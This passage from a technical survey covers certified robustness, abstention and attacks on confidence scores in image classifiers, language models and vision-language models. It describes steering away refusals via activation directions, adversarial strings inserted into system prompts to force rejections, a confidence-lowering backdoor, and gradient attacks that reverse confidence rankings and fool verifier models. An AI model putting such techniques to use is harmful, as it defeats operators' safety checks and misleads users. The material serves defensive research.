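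The radii are also small. An ℓ2 change of 0.14 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 color image changes each value by about a tenth of a color step. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still compares methods at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. At 8/255, plain IBP remains among the best methods for operators who prioritize clean accuracy.

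An adversary who exceeds the budget can obtain certificates for wrong answers. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) makes large but visually subtle changes that move an image far into a wrong class. In one case, a smoothed classifier certified the original ImageNet photograph with a radius of 0.13 and the altered version, which it misclassified, with a radius of 0.24. Both certificates are valid, because a certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the radius. A classifier can certify every input and still have low accuracy, as *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defenses, points out. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that rounding in software can also make the reported radius larger than the theorem supports.

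None of these certificates guarantees that right answers keep higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 gives a right answer a confidence of 0.90 and a wrong answer 0.60. Under the basic smoothing bounds for an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the right answer could fall to 0.61 and the wrong one could rise to 0.90. The bounds would prove that the order is preserved only if the wrong answer started below 0.24. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that existing certificates for uncertainty and prediction sets do not ensure that confidence keeps separating right answers from wrong ones. Their attack on models that answer questions about images reverses the confidence ranking without changing any answers.

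## Rejection and perturbation in language models

Almost all the results so far concern image classifiers with a fixed set of classes. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and writes text in reply. Coverage, selective risk and AUROC still apply, because they only require someone to judge whether each answer is right. Robust error with rejection also requires a set of perturbations that leave the right answer unchanged. A rejection penalty that depends on the size of the perturbation requires a measure of distance between inputs as well.

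These definitions also assume that a system either answers or rejects, but a language model can do both in one reply, for example by disputing a question's premise and then giving a date anyway. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, made three models abstain by altering their internal activations. One of them, Qwen 3.5, abstained outright in 28% of its replies and both abstained and attempted an answer in another 60%. Its coverage is 12% if the evaluator counts the mixed replies as rejections, or 72% if they count as answers.

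### Three ways to withhold an answer

The closest equivalent of a selective classifier is a language model with a threshold on a confidence score. The model always writes an answer, and the operator withholds it if the score is too low. Alternatively, a developer can train the model to write "I don't know". TruthRL, for example, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This amounts to Chow's rule with c = 0.5, so the model should abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right.

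*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches at the same coverage, without an adversary, using three models and three sets of factual questions. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers, and 59.5% for a threshold on the model's own token probabilities. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk, mainly because its training also improved the answers. Training the models for accuracy alone and then setting a threshold on a probe of their hidden states gave an average risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, but did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. A threshold also lets the operator change the coverage later, whereas abstention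 training fixes it.

Models also refuse harmful requests, often when they know the answer. An accurate answer to such a request is a failure, and the model should decline even the unperturbed version. Robust error with rejection would count that refusal as an error. Experiments with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusal, are therefore evidence about abstention only to the extent that refusal and abstention share a mechanism.

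### Do abstention and refusal share a mechanism?

Researchers study how language models decline prompts by looking for directions in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They average the activations over prompts the model should decline and subtract the average over similar prompts it should answer. Adding the resulting direction to the activations should make the model decline more often, and subtracting it, less often. Researchers can compare two such directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

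The measured similarity between abstention and refusal ranges from weak to strong. Son, Kim and colleagues (*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, 2026) found values between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. Lim and colleagues found values between 0.25 and 0.68 in three. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, 2026) computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests in Qwen3-4B. The direction for harmful requests had a similarity of 0.19 with the one for missing knowledge and 0.09 with the one for ambiguous questions. Two random directions in a model of that size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

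The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and similar wording. One prompt in each set asks about something that doesn't exist, one makes a comparable but sensitive request, and the other two are answerable versions of these. This controls for topic, but a question about a fictional person's phone number also resembles an invasion of privacy, which could increase the overlap. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction midway between them. This adds no information beyond the cosine similarities, since any two directions with a similarity of 0.70 have projections of 0.92, and even two unrelated ones have 0.71.

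The overlap is also asymmetric. Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the sensitive requests from their answerable versions, and it could also distinguish the unanswerable questions from theirs with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the unanswerable questions reached only 58% to 63% on the sensitive requests, where guessing would give 50%.

Changing either abstention or refusal can affect the other, even when their directions differ. Lim and colleagues computed a shared abstention direction from three sets of harmless questions, which lacked evidence, had no solution or rested on a false premise. When they subtracted it, the models answered 72% to 100% of 100 harmful requests, compared with almost none before. Of the models' replies, 84% were harmful for Llama, 36% for Qwen and 94% for Gemma. Removing the part of the direction that overlapped with refusal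 weakened the effect in Qwen and Gemma but hardly at all in Llama, where the share of requests answered fell from 88% to 87%. The cosine similarity between the directions therefore doesn't fully explain the connection. Itai and colleagues saw a change to refusal affect abstention. After they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, Qwen3-4B named an actress for a film character that doesn't exist.

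*AbstentionOPSD* (2026), in contrast, finds little overlap between how abstention training and refusal training would change the weights of Qwen3-4B. The changes from training on a single abstention example and from training on refusals have a cosine similarity of −0.03. After the abstention training, the model refused 98.4% of harmful requests, up from 93.8%. These results are compatible with those of Lim and colleagues, because a model can learn to abstain more without losing its refusals, even if suppressing abstention can break them.

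All of these experiments changed activations or weights, which someone who can only enter prompts can't do. They don't show that a prompt that bypasses refusal also makes a model answer questions it should abstain from answering.

### Abstention caused by the prompt

The wording of a prompt can make a model abstain on questions it could answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 true-or-false logic questions, then added "Unknown" as a third option. Average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the questions. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed that rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option had little effect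 on multiple-choice questions.

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked the same models the questions on which they had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that the models had abstained because of a bias and not because they couldn't answer. But guessing would give 50%, and the models averaged about 79% on all the questions, so they had mostly abstained on harder ones. Abstaining lowered their error rate on the questions they answered from about 21% to about 9%. Under Chow's rule, abstaining on a question with a 66% chance of success is correct whenever a rejection costs less than 0.34. The extra option changed how readily the models abstained, but their abstentions still carried information about uncertainty.

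Some of these "Unknown" replies may not be abstentions. In both datasets, "Unknown" is also the correct label for conclusions that the premises neither prove nor disprove, so choosing it may be a claim about the logic, which is wrong for these questions. When asked, the models attributed at least 94.6% of these choices to the question being unanswerable. If "Unknown" counts as wrong, adding the option raised the error rate from 21% to 40%.

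Anyone who can add a line to the prompt may be able to force rejections without access to the model's weights. Larger models may resist this better, since the larger instruction-tuned Gemma models chose "Unknown" less often.

The prompt's format can also affect the confidence score. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring this effect by holding the answer fixed, changing the instructions in irrelevant ways, and taking the standard deviation of the score. This measures typical variation over a chosen list of prompts, whereas an adversary would look for the worst prompt.

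### What counts as a small change to a text?

Perturbing a photograph within a budget of 8/255 usually doesn't change what it shows, but changing a single word of a text can change the right answer. In one of Itai and colleagues' paired questions, the user asks when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out. Without "2006", the question could refer to more than one film, so the right response is to abstain or ask which one. Changing "2006" to "1967" produces another clear question with a different answer.

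Four common kinds of change differ in how well they preserve the answer and whether they have a natural distance.

| Change | Does the right answer stay the same? | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | Usually for close synonyms, often not for names, numbers or negations | Number of words replaced |
| Character edits | Usually, if a reader still recognizes the word, but not in numbers or codes | Edit distance in characters |
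| Added string | Usually for gibberish, not for new facts or instructions | Number of tokens added, in one direction only |
| Free rewording | Yes, if it is a true paraphrase, but someone has to judge that | None that reliably tracks meaning |

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptDel* that this distance is no longer symmetric if the adversary may only insert or only delete. For example, an adversary who may only insert can turn "cat" into "cart" with one insertion but cannot turn "cart" into "cat".

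A perturbation budget that is too large includes texts whose correct label has changed. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied detectors that classify requests as harmful or safe. They note that 20 added tokens are enough to ask the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. A detector that labels the new request safe may well be right, so robustness to every 20-token addition isn't desirable.

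### Tramèr's theorems under edit distance

Tramèr states the theorems for any metric, but the examples all use images. The proof that turns a detector into a classifier needs only symmetry and the triangle inequality, and edit distance satisfies both if the adversary can insert, delete and substitute. A detector robust to four edits therefore seems to yield a slow classifier robust to two, although Tramèr does not state this. When the detector rejects a text, the classifier searches all texts within two edits of it for one that the detector accepts.

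Conversely, a classifier robust to two edits yields a slow detector robust to four, because two texts that are four edits apart always have a text halfway between them. Halving an odd budget rounds down, so a detector robust to five edits only guarantees a classifier robust to two. The argument also requires the classifier to be right on the halfway text, which may be gibberish, so it fails if the budget allows only fluent sentences.

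The slow classifier is much faster on short texts than on images. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token text has about two million neighbors within one edit and two trillion within two, compared with up to 10²⁹³¹ images for the CIFAR-10 search. A detector robust to two edits would therefore give a classifier robust to one edit that could be run in practice, though it would need a lot of computation. This weakens the objection that the theorem requires unrealistic computation, at least for short texts.

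However, the theorem is useful only if clean texts with different answers are far apart. The two questions about *Casino Royale* are one edit apart, so no detector can answer both correctly and be robust to one edit on either. Sorting news articles by topic suits the theorem better, because a few edits rarely change an article's topic.

If the adversary can only add tokens at the end, a reject option adds no robustness. Suppose a detector is robust to any added string of up to 20 tokens. A classifier can remove tokens from the end, one at a time, until the detector accepts the text. It stops no later than the original text, and every longer text it tries is the original plus at most 20 tokens, which the detector either rejects or classifies correctly. The classifier is therefore robust to the same strings, using at most 21 calls to the detector. This is also an inference, and it holds only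 when the added string leaves the right answer unchanged.

These arguments don't cover free rewording, which has no distance measure and therefore no budget to halve and no bounded set of texts to search. Requiring two texts to be close in meaning instead doesn't help, because several small changes in meaning can add up to a large one. A detector that handles every acceptable rewording of the original may still fail on a rewording of a rewording, which the slow classifier might find in its search.

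### Smoothing by random deletion

Gaussian noise can't be added to words. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version of randomized smoothing that instead deletes parts of the input at random, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to text classification with more than two classes. To make each noisy copy, the method deletes each token of the text with probability p. The classifier then labels every copy, and the final label is chosen by vote, as before.

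If an adversary substitutes r tokens, the random deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ, and what remains then has the same distribution as it would for the original text. A label's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If p = 0.9 and a label has 95% of the votes, it keeps at least 54% after five substitutions, so it is sure to win. After six, the guaranteed share is only 48%, which is too low to certify the label. The general bound from Huang and colleagues also covers insertions and deletions. With the same numbers, it certifies up to six insertions or 21 deletions, ignoring sampling error.

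The same bounds could certify that a selective text classifier either answers correctly or abstains. Suppose the system answers only when a label has more than half of the votes, and the strongest wrong label has 20%. Three substitutions can raise that label's share to at most 47%, so they can't make the system give a wrong answer. This works for any fixed set of labels, including a multiple-choice question with an "I don't know" option. As with images, the certificate doesn't show that the label is right.

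Deleting enough words to certify a prediction can leave the classifier with very little of the text. With p = 0.9, it gets about two words of a 20-word question. It gets about half the words with p = 0.5, but then the method can't certify even one substitution. Huang and colleagues adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text, because longer texts can usually still be classified after more deletion. They report that this increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, each further edit multiplies that number by roughly ten million, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude would correspond to only about four more edits.

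Chen and colleagues randomly replaced tokens in the input to safety detectors. They certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 token substitutions, and one based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41, though the second figure covers only changes within an added string. These certificates guarantee that the detector will still flag a harmful request after small changes, but they don't limit what the language model itself writes.

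### Long prompts and open-ended answers

Prompts for language models can run to thousands of tokens, and an adversary may control a whole passage. The largest number of substitutions that deletion smoothing can certify depends on the deletion probability p, not on the length of the text. Certifying r substitutions requires pʳ to exceed one half, even when the vote is unanimous, so the classifier can keep only a fraction of about 0.7/r of the tokens. If the adversary can replace a tenth of the prompt, about seven random tokens remain whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 10,000, which is too few for most tasks.

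Random deletion would also damage the operator's instructions. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore keeps the system prompt and chat template fixed and randomizes only the user's query. This assumes that the attack is in the query.

Open-ended answers cause a different problem, because smoothing counts votes for identical labels. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer but would count as different labels, and two long answers rarely match. The system could group answers by meaning, but then the certificate would depend on how reliably it groups them.

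*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) uses a weaker certificate for a system that works from clinical notes. The method tries 100 random changes to an example and certifies it if the results imply that at least 95% of such changes leave the output stable. With a language model, 5 of 20 examples passed. The certificate covers only random changes, so it does not protect against a change that an adversary picks. The system could also abstain, but it did so less often on deliberately manipulated inputs (43.3%) than on clean ones (55.0%), so abstention was not a useful sign of manipulation.

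### A guarantee for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid the need for a distance by limiting what a model can write in response to any prompt at all. Their method, VALID, keeps a language model on a chosen topic with the help of a small guide model trained only on texts about that topic. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes a reply y of N tokens to the prompt x.
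2. VALID compares L(y|x), the probability the language model gave this reply, with G(y), the probability the guide model gives it without seeing the prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, it returns the reply. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then returns "Abstained".

The probability of returning a particular reply y is therefore at most 2ᵏᴺ · T · G(y). The adversary can't raise this bound by changing the prompt, because the guide model doesn't take the prompt as input. Suppose k = 3, T = 1 and the reply has 20 tokens. If the guide model gives the tokens of an off-topic reply an average probability of 1/64, the bound is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. For an on-topic reply with an average of 1/8, the bound is 1, so it doesn't restrict the reply's probability.

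Emde and colleagues applied VALID to Llama-3-8B for medical questions. Without it, the model scored 73.4% on the PubMedQA benchmark. When they required a bound of 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic reply in a test set, the score fell to 66.7%, because VALID also rejected some correct answers. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7%.

The bound applies to each reply separately, and there are so many possible off-topic replies that their total probability could still be high. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute this total. The guarantee covers the topic of an answer, not its truth. In their example, "Once a year" is a sensible answer about filing taxes, but a tax chatbot might also accept it as advice on how often to shower. VALID also doesn't limit forced rejections, since a prompt that leads the model off topic makes it abstain.

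None of these certificates proves that, for every edit an adversary could make to the prompt, an open-ended answer will be either correct or withheld. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes guarantees for abstention. Such a guarantee protects against attacks only if it holds for prompts an adversary chooses, not just on average over ordinary prompts.

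## Attacks on the confidence of language models

An operator who withholds a language model's low-confidence answers relies on the confidence score. On image classifiers, attacks such as ACE make that score unreliable without changing any predicted labels. Researchers have tried similar attacks on language models by editing the prompt text and, for models that also accept images, by perturbing the image. So far, the image attacks have done much more damage.

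### Lowering a stated confidence

The simplest confidence readout is a percentage that the model states along with its answer. It works even when the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked this readout mainly in Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. They used 200 questions from each of three benchmarks and asked for the percentage in four ways:

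- The model gives its answer and a percentage directly.
- It reasons first, then gives both.
- It gives a percentage for each step of its reasoning and another for the final answer.
- It answers several times, and the system averages the percentages and takes the most common answer.

The attacks change a few words or letters of the question, ask it again, and look for changes that lower the model's confidence percentage. One attack deletes each word in turn to see which deletions affect the percentage most, then replaces words with synonyms, starting with those. Another substitutes, swaps or removes words at random, and a third adds random typos. An automatic check is supposed to reject edits that change the question's meaning.

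| Models | Attack | Average drop, in points | Questions where confidence fell | Average drop on those | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Synonyms | 5.8 | 29% | 18.5 | 22% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Substitute, swap or remove | 7.6 | 43% | 17.6 | 42% | 74% |
| Llama-3-70B | Substitute, swap or remove | 4.7 | 33% | 13.2 | 27% | 62% |
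| GPT-4o | Substitute, swap or remove | 4.8 | 38% | 11.1 | 13% | 33% |

Successful attacks would typically lower an answer's confidence from 90% to between 71% and 79%, so a threshold of 80% would reject it. The larger models were only slightly more robust. All four models are now several generations old.

How the model was asked for its confidence made a big difference. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, the synonym attack lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on only 3.5% of the questions when the model gave a percentage directly, but it lowered the final percentage on 44.5% when the model gave one for each step. Averaging several answers did not help either. On the StrategyQA benchmark, the same attack lowered Llama-3-8B's averaged percentage on 74% of the questions, from 89.9% to 74.3% overall. This may be partly because an average falls whenever any one of the percentages does.

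An attacker can also prepare a single string of words that lowers confidence on many questions. Obadinma and Zhu started with random strings of words about uncertainty, then repeatedly combined and altered the ones that lowered confidence most on a set of training questions. When added to the system prompt, the final strings lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence on new questions by 10.3 points on average and by 29.5 in the worst case. Random words about uncertainty lowered it by only 0.3. GPT-3.5's confidence fell by 1.6 points, or by 6.7 with a version of the attack that used more natural sentences. An attacker who inserted such a string into a system prompt could force rejections for every user.

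Standard defenses against jailbreaks did not solve the problem. Paraphrasing the prompt changed Llama-3-8B's stated confidence on 34% to 92% of questions even without an attack. In one test, paraphrasing lowered average confidence by 0.5 points on clean prompts and by 34.5 points on prompts containing the attacker's string. Filters for suspicious text let most attacks through.

### Wrong answers at unchanged confidence

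All of these attacks lower confidence, so their direct effect on a system with a confidence threshold is to make it reject inputs. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) shows that an attacker who controls training can also plant a backdoor that greatly lowers a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions containing a trigger, without changing its answers.

There is much less evidence that edits to a text can raise confidence in a wrong answer. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) put an adversarial prompt before questions to Llama-3-8B to disrupt its confidence scores. According to Khanmohammadi and colleagues, such changes make the scores worse at ranking answers, but this can happen because confidence falls in right answers or because it rises in wrong ones. Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise confidence. They consider it possible but expect smaller effects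 because the models already give high percentages.

The high confidence that language models state is a problem for an operator even when nobody attacks it, because a wrong answer may still pass the threshold. Obadinma and Zhu tested models on sentiment questions that other researchers had altered to cause mistakes. The alterations reduced accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. When Obadinma and Zhu removed the words of a question one after another, answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value, even with most of the question gone.

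A typo attack on GPT-3.5 shows how wrong answers can avoid rejection. On 200 medical questions for which GPT-3.5 gave its confidence directly as a percentage, the attack changed 62% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones, but it lowered confidence on only 18.5% of the questions. So at least 43% of the answers changed with no drop in confidence. If GPT-3.5 had originally answered more than about 60 questions correctly, some of these must have been right answers that became wrong.

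The rates of changed answers need some caution, since removing a word such as "not" can change which answer is right. Also, the typo attack changed 100% of Llama-3-8B's right answers on TruthfulQA with reasoning, but the published percentages imply that only 7 of its 200 answers were right before the attack.

### Using confidence to guide the search

An attacker can also use stated confidence as feedback while looking for a text that changes the answer. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, did this with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as judging whether a review is positive. Their attack works as follows:

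1. Ask the model for several guesses at the label, then for its confidence in each guess on a five-level scale from "lowest" to "highest".
2. Convert the levels into 1 to 5 points and add up the points for each label. A label's share of the points serves as its probability.
3. Choose up to five words at random and try synonyms for each, keeping a synonym if it lowers the current label's share.
4. Stop when the label changes.

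Suppose the model guesses "true" five times with high confidence, worth 4 points each, and "false" once with low confidence, worth 2 points. Ignoring small constants in the formula, "true" gets 20/22 of the points, or 91%. If a synonym lowers two of the "true" guesses to medium confidence, worth 3 points each, the share becomes 18/20, or 90%. The label is the same, but the attacker has learned from the drop that the synonym helps.

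Earlier attacks that used only the predicted label had no confidence scores to guide them. The best of them, SSPAttack, replaces many words until the label changes, then undoes as many replacements as it can without changing the label back. Formento and colleagues report that their confidence-guided method succeeds more often than SSPAttack, with fewer queries and smaller changes in meaning.

This attack does not try to get past a confidence threshold. It often ends with the wrong label only narrowly ahead, as do the image attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, and a threshold on the same score might well reject the result. To get the error accepted, the attacker would have to keep searching to maximize the wrong label's share, much as Stutz and colleagues did with images. Formento and colleagues mention this possibility, but their algorithm stops before that step.

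An operator who shows users a confidence score also helps attackers. Hiding the score gives little protection if attackers can ask the model for one.

### Reversing the ranking through an image

A vision-language model takes an image along with text. An attacker can use gradients to make tiny changes to the image's pixel values, which isn't possible with words. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used this to extend ACE from a single label to a complete written answer. They tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters (InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B). For each model and each of three benchmarks of questions about images (GQA, VQAv2 and POPE), they collected 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones.

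The attacks targeted seven confidence readouts. One is the probability of the answer's tokens. Two are probes of the hidden states: P(IK), which reads them just before the answer begins, and SAPLMA, which reads them at its last token. Two others measure how stable the answer is when the model's internal activations change. FULL combines the individual readouts, and COUPLED is a probe restricted to the directions in the hidden states that determine the answer. Each attack ran 15 steps of PGD on the pixels with a budget of 8/255, pushing the score in the same directions as ACE. It kept the image that moved the score furthest without changing any token of the answer. The model then answered again, and the result was discarded if the new answer differed from the old one by even one character.

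This check removed 41 of 12,000 items. The table shows the median AUROC of the seven readouts, with the range over the three benchmarks. The last column covers only P(IK) and SAPLMA.

| Model | Clean images | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.724–0.797 | 0.000–0.016 | 0.291–0.391 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.780–0.795 | 0.000–0.039 | 0.287–0.367 |
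| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.745–0.828 | 0.000–0.020 | 0.304–0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.733–0.774 | 0.008–0.086 | 0.362–0.435 |

When the attacker knew which answers were right, nearly every wrong answer received higher confidence than nearly every right one. The AUROC fell below chance in 83 of the 84 combinations of model, benchmark and readout. These figures use the most damaging of several attack results for each image. With one result per image, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers with identical wording still averaged only 0.07 to 0.15 for six of the seven readouts.

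The exception was COUPLED for Molmo on POPE, with an AUROC of 0.520. POPE has yes-or-no answers, so about half of the pairs of right and wrong answers have the same wording. For almost two-thirds of those pairs, the attack could not move the scores far enough to overlap. But 0.520 is not clearly above chance, and a score that depends only on the answer's wording had a higher AUROC, 0.587.

A guaranteed limit on how far an attack can move any score could rule out such a reversal. If no allowed perturbation can move a score by more than 0.1, a right answer scored 0.8 must stay above a wrong one scored 0.5, because the scores can get no closer than 0.7 and 0.6. None of the readouts came close to a useful limit. SAPLMA with LLaVA on GQA would need a limit of 0.12, but the attack moved the score by 0.355 on average and by as much as 0.995.

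### An attacker who lacks the right answers

An attacker using ACE must know which answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues removed this requirement by using the model's confidence on the clean image instead. Their attacker treats confident answers as right and lowers their scores, and treats the others as wrong and raises theirs.

This works because the readout is informative, and a better readout gives this attacker a better substitute for the true labels. Exactly reversing the order of the clean scores would turn an AUROC of A into 1 − A. For P(IK) with InternVL on POPE, the clean AUROC was 0.804, so an exact reversal would give 0.196. The attack lowered it to 0.262.

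The attack without labels pushed both probes below chance, to between 0.262 and 0.461, for every model and benchmark. Khanmohammadi and colleagues left out the other five readouts because they had no separate clean data for deciding what counts as high confidence.

### Does the rest of the output have to change?

The attack preserves the most likely token at each position but can change the probabilities of all the other tokens, and this change alone might have reversed the confidence scores. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this by limiting the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to 0.2 nats at every position in the answer.

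With InternVL on GQA, the attack lowered SAPLMA's AUROC from 0.810 to 0.017 without the limit and to 0.430 with it. The drop with the limit was 0.380, or 48% of the 0.793 drop without it. Across all models and benchmarks, the limited attack kept 62% of the drop on average, and the AUROC was below chance every time. With a limit of 0.05 nats, it kept 36%, and the AUROC was below chance in only 4 of 12 cases. Each test used 100 to 150 items.

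For three of the models, 0.2 nats is a loose limit, 22 to 68 times the change caused by altering the pixels by one gray level. The evidence is strongest for Gemma, because a change of one gray level shifts its output by 0.11 nats. Under the 0.2-nat limit, the attack on Gemma kept 83% to 93% of its effect. Gemma's sampled answers differed from the clean ones no more than two clean samples differ from each other, so monitoring them would not reveal such an attack.

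### When the threshold does more harm than good

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the practical damage by setting a threshold on FULL that accepted 10% of the wrong answers on clean images, then attacking the images without changing the threshold. An attack aimed at token probability instead of FULL still made the system accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected. The highest rate was for InternVL on POPE, where the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 0.744 to 0.182. An attack aimed at FULL reduced that accuracy to 0.081.

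Half of the answers in these tests were wrong by design. The next table shows what the accuracy of accepted answers on POPE would be at each model's normal error rate.

| Model | No threshold | Threshold, clean images | Attack on token probability | Attack on FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 89.5% | 96.1% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.1% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 87.8% | 96.4% | 72.9% | 56.0% |
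| Gemma-3-12B | 85.5% | 96.9% | 90.9% | 43.7% |

Across the three benchmarks, accepted answers were less accurate than the model's answers without a threshold in 8 of 12 cases under the first attack and in all 12 under the second. Other thresholds gave similar results. AURC, the average selective risk, rose from 0.30 to 0.80. With half of the answers wrong, it would be 0.85 if every wrong answer had higher confidence than every correct one.

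As with ACE, accepted errors cannot exceed the normal error rate, which is 10.5% for InternVL on POPE. But under the attack on FULL, the system accepted most of those errors and fewer than a tenth of the right answers. The operator would get almost as many errors as without a threshold and would also have to send most of the right answers to a person.

InternVL's threshold on POPE was also poor before the attack. The published figures imply that it accepted only about 29% of the right answers on clean images.

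### Training a probe to resist the attack

Khanmohammadi and colleagues next tried adversarial training on the probes. They added to the usual loss a penalty on the largest change in the probe's output across a set of attacked versions of each image, and tried four weights for the penalty. They decided in advance to count a probe as successful only if its AUROC was above 0.55 under attack and its clean AUROC was above that of a score based only on the answer's wording.

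No probe succeeded on any combination of model and benchmark. For Gemma on POPE, the smallest penalty gave an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack, while the largest gave 0.629 on clean images and 0.385 under attack. The highest AUROC under attack was 0.536, for LLaVA on POPE.

This training changes the probe but not the model whose hidden states it reads, so the probe can become more stable only by ignoring the directions in which the attack moves those states. These directions also carry much of the information about whether the answer is right. In the extreme, a probe that always outputs the same number is perfectly stable, but its AUROC is 0.5.

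Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained only the probe and did not retrain the vision-language models. In 11 of the 12 cases, they also trained it against a weaker attack than the one they used for testing. This is a weaker test than the adversarial training that works for image classifiers, which changes the whole network and can make the hidden states more stable. The results show that adding a probe afterward is unlikely to repair a vulnerable model, but training a model from the start to resist these attacks might still work.

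### Asking a second model

An operator could instead show the image, the question and the answer to a separate model, called a verifier, and ask it whether the answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 12 pairs, with each of the four models answering in some and verifying in others. The attacker always had full access to the answering model and again had to leave its answer unchanged.

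| What the attacker can use | Verifier's average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| No access to the verifier | 0.571 |
| The verifier's accept-or-reject decisions | 0.601 |
| The verifier's confidence scores, 600 queries | 0.480 |
| The verifier's gradients | 0.287 |

Images designed to fool the answering model had little effect on the verifier, although the answering model's own readout had an AUROC of only about 0.05 on them. When the attacker could query the verifier's scores, the verifier's average AUROC fell below chance. Attacks using gradients lowered it to 0.223 in the nine pairs where the attacker could compute the gradients exactly.

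Attacks on the verifier took longest to succeed on images where its initial confidence was very high, because a small perturbation could not move its score across the threshold. A better verifier may be highly confident on more images. The verifiers in this test performed poorly even without an attack, and two of the pairs did no better than chance. Replacing an internal readout with one of these verifiers would reduce accuracy on clean images and would protect against attacks only while attackers cannot query the verifier.

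### Compression and noise

One defense tries to remove the perturbation before the input reaches the model, and another tries to average it away. With strong JPEG compression, the attack could still move P(IK) over 38% to 76% of the original range, and the compression changed 3% to 36% of the model's answers. The attacker in this test did not know about the compression, so an adaptive attack would probably do better.

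Averaging SAPLMA's scores over noisy copies of the image, as in randomized smoothing, withstood an attack prepared without the noise but not an adaptive attack that took the noise into account. With a noise level of 0.16, LLaVA's AUROC on GQA was 0.808 on clean images, 0.784 under the first attack and 0.200 under the adaptive one. Results were similar in the other cases tested, which did not include Molmo or Gemma.

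This is consistent with the certified bounds on smoothed confidence scores, which cover only small ℓ2 perturbations. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 color image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12, or 76 times the noise level. At that distance, the bounds allow almost any score.

### How far the results reach

The attack needs the model's gradients, so it mainly threatens systems built on models whose weights anyone can download. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues optimized images against one model and showed them to another, the AUROC of token probability fell by at most 0.05, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 on the original model. A single perturbation applied to every image did little more damage than random noise. The attacker therefore has to run a new search for each image, and the attack fails if the operator re-encodes the image in a way that disrupts the perturbation. At 8/255,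 people can notice some of the changes if they look closely.

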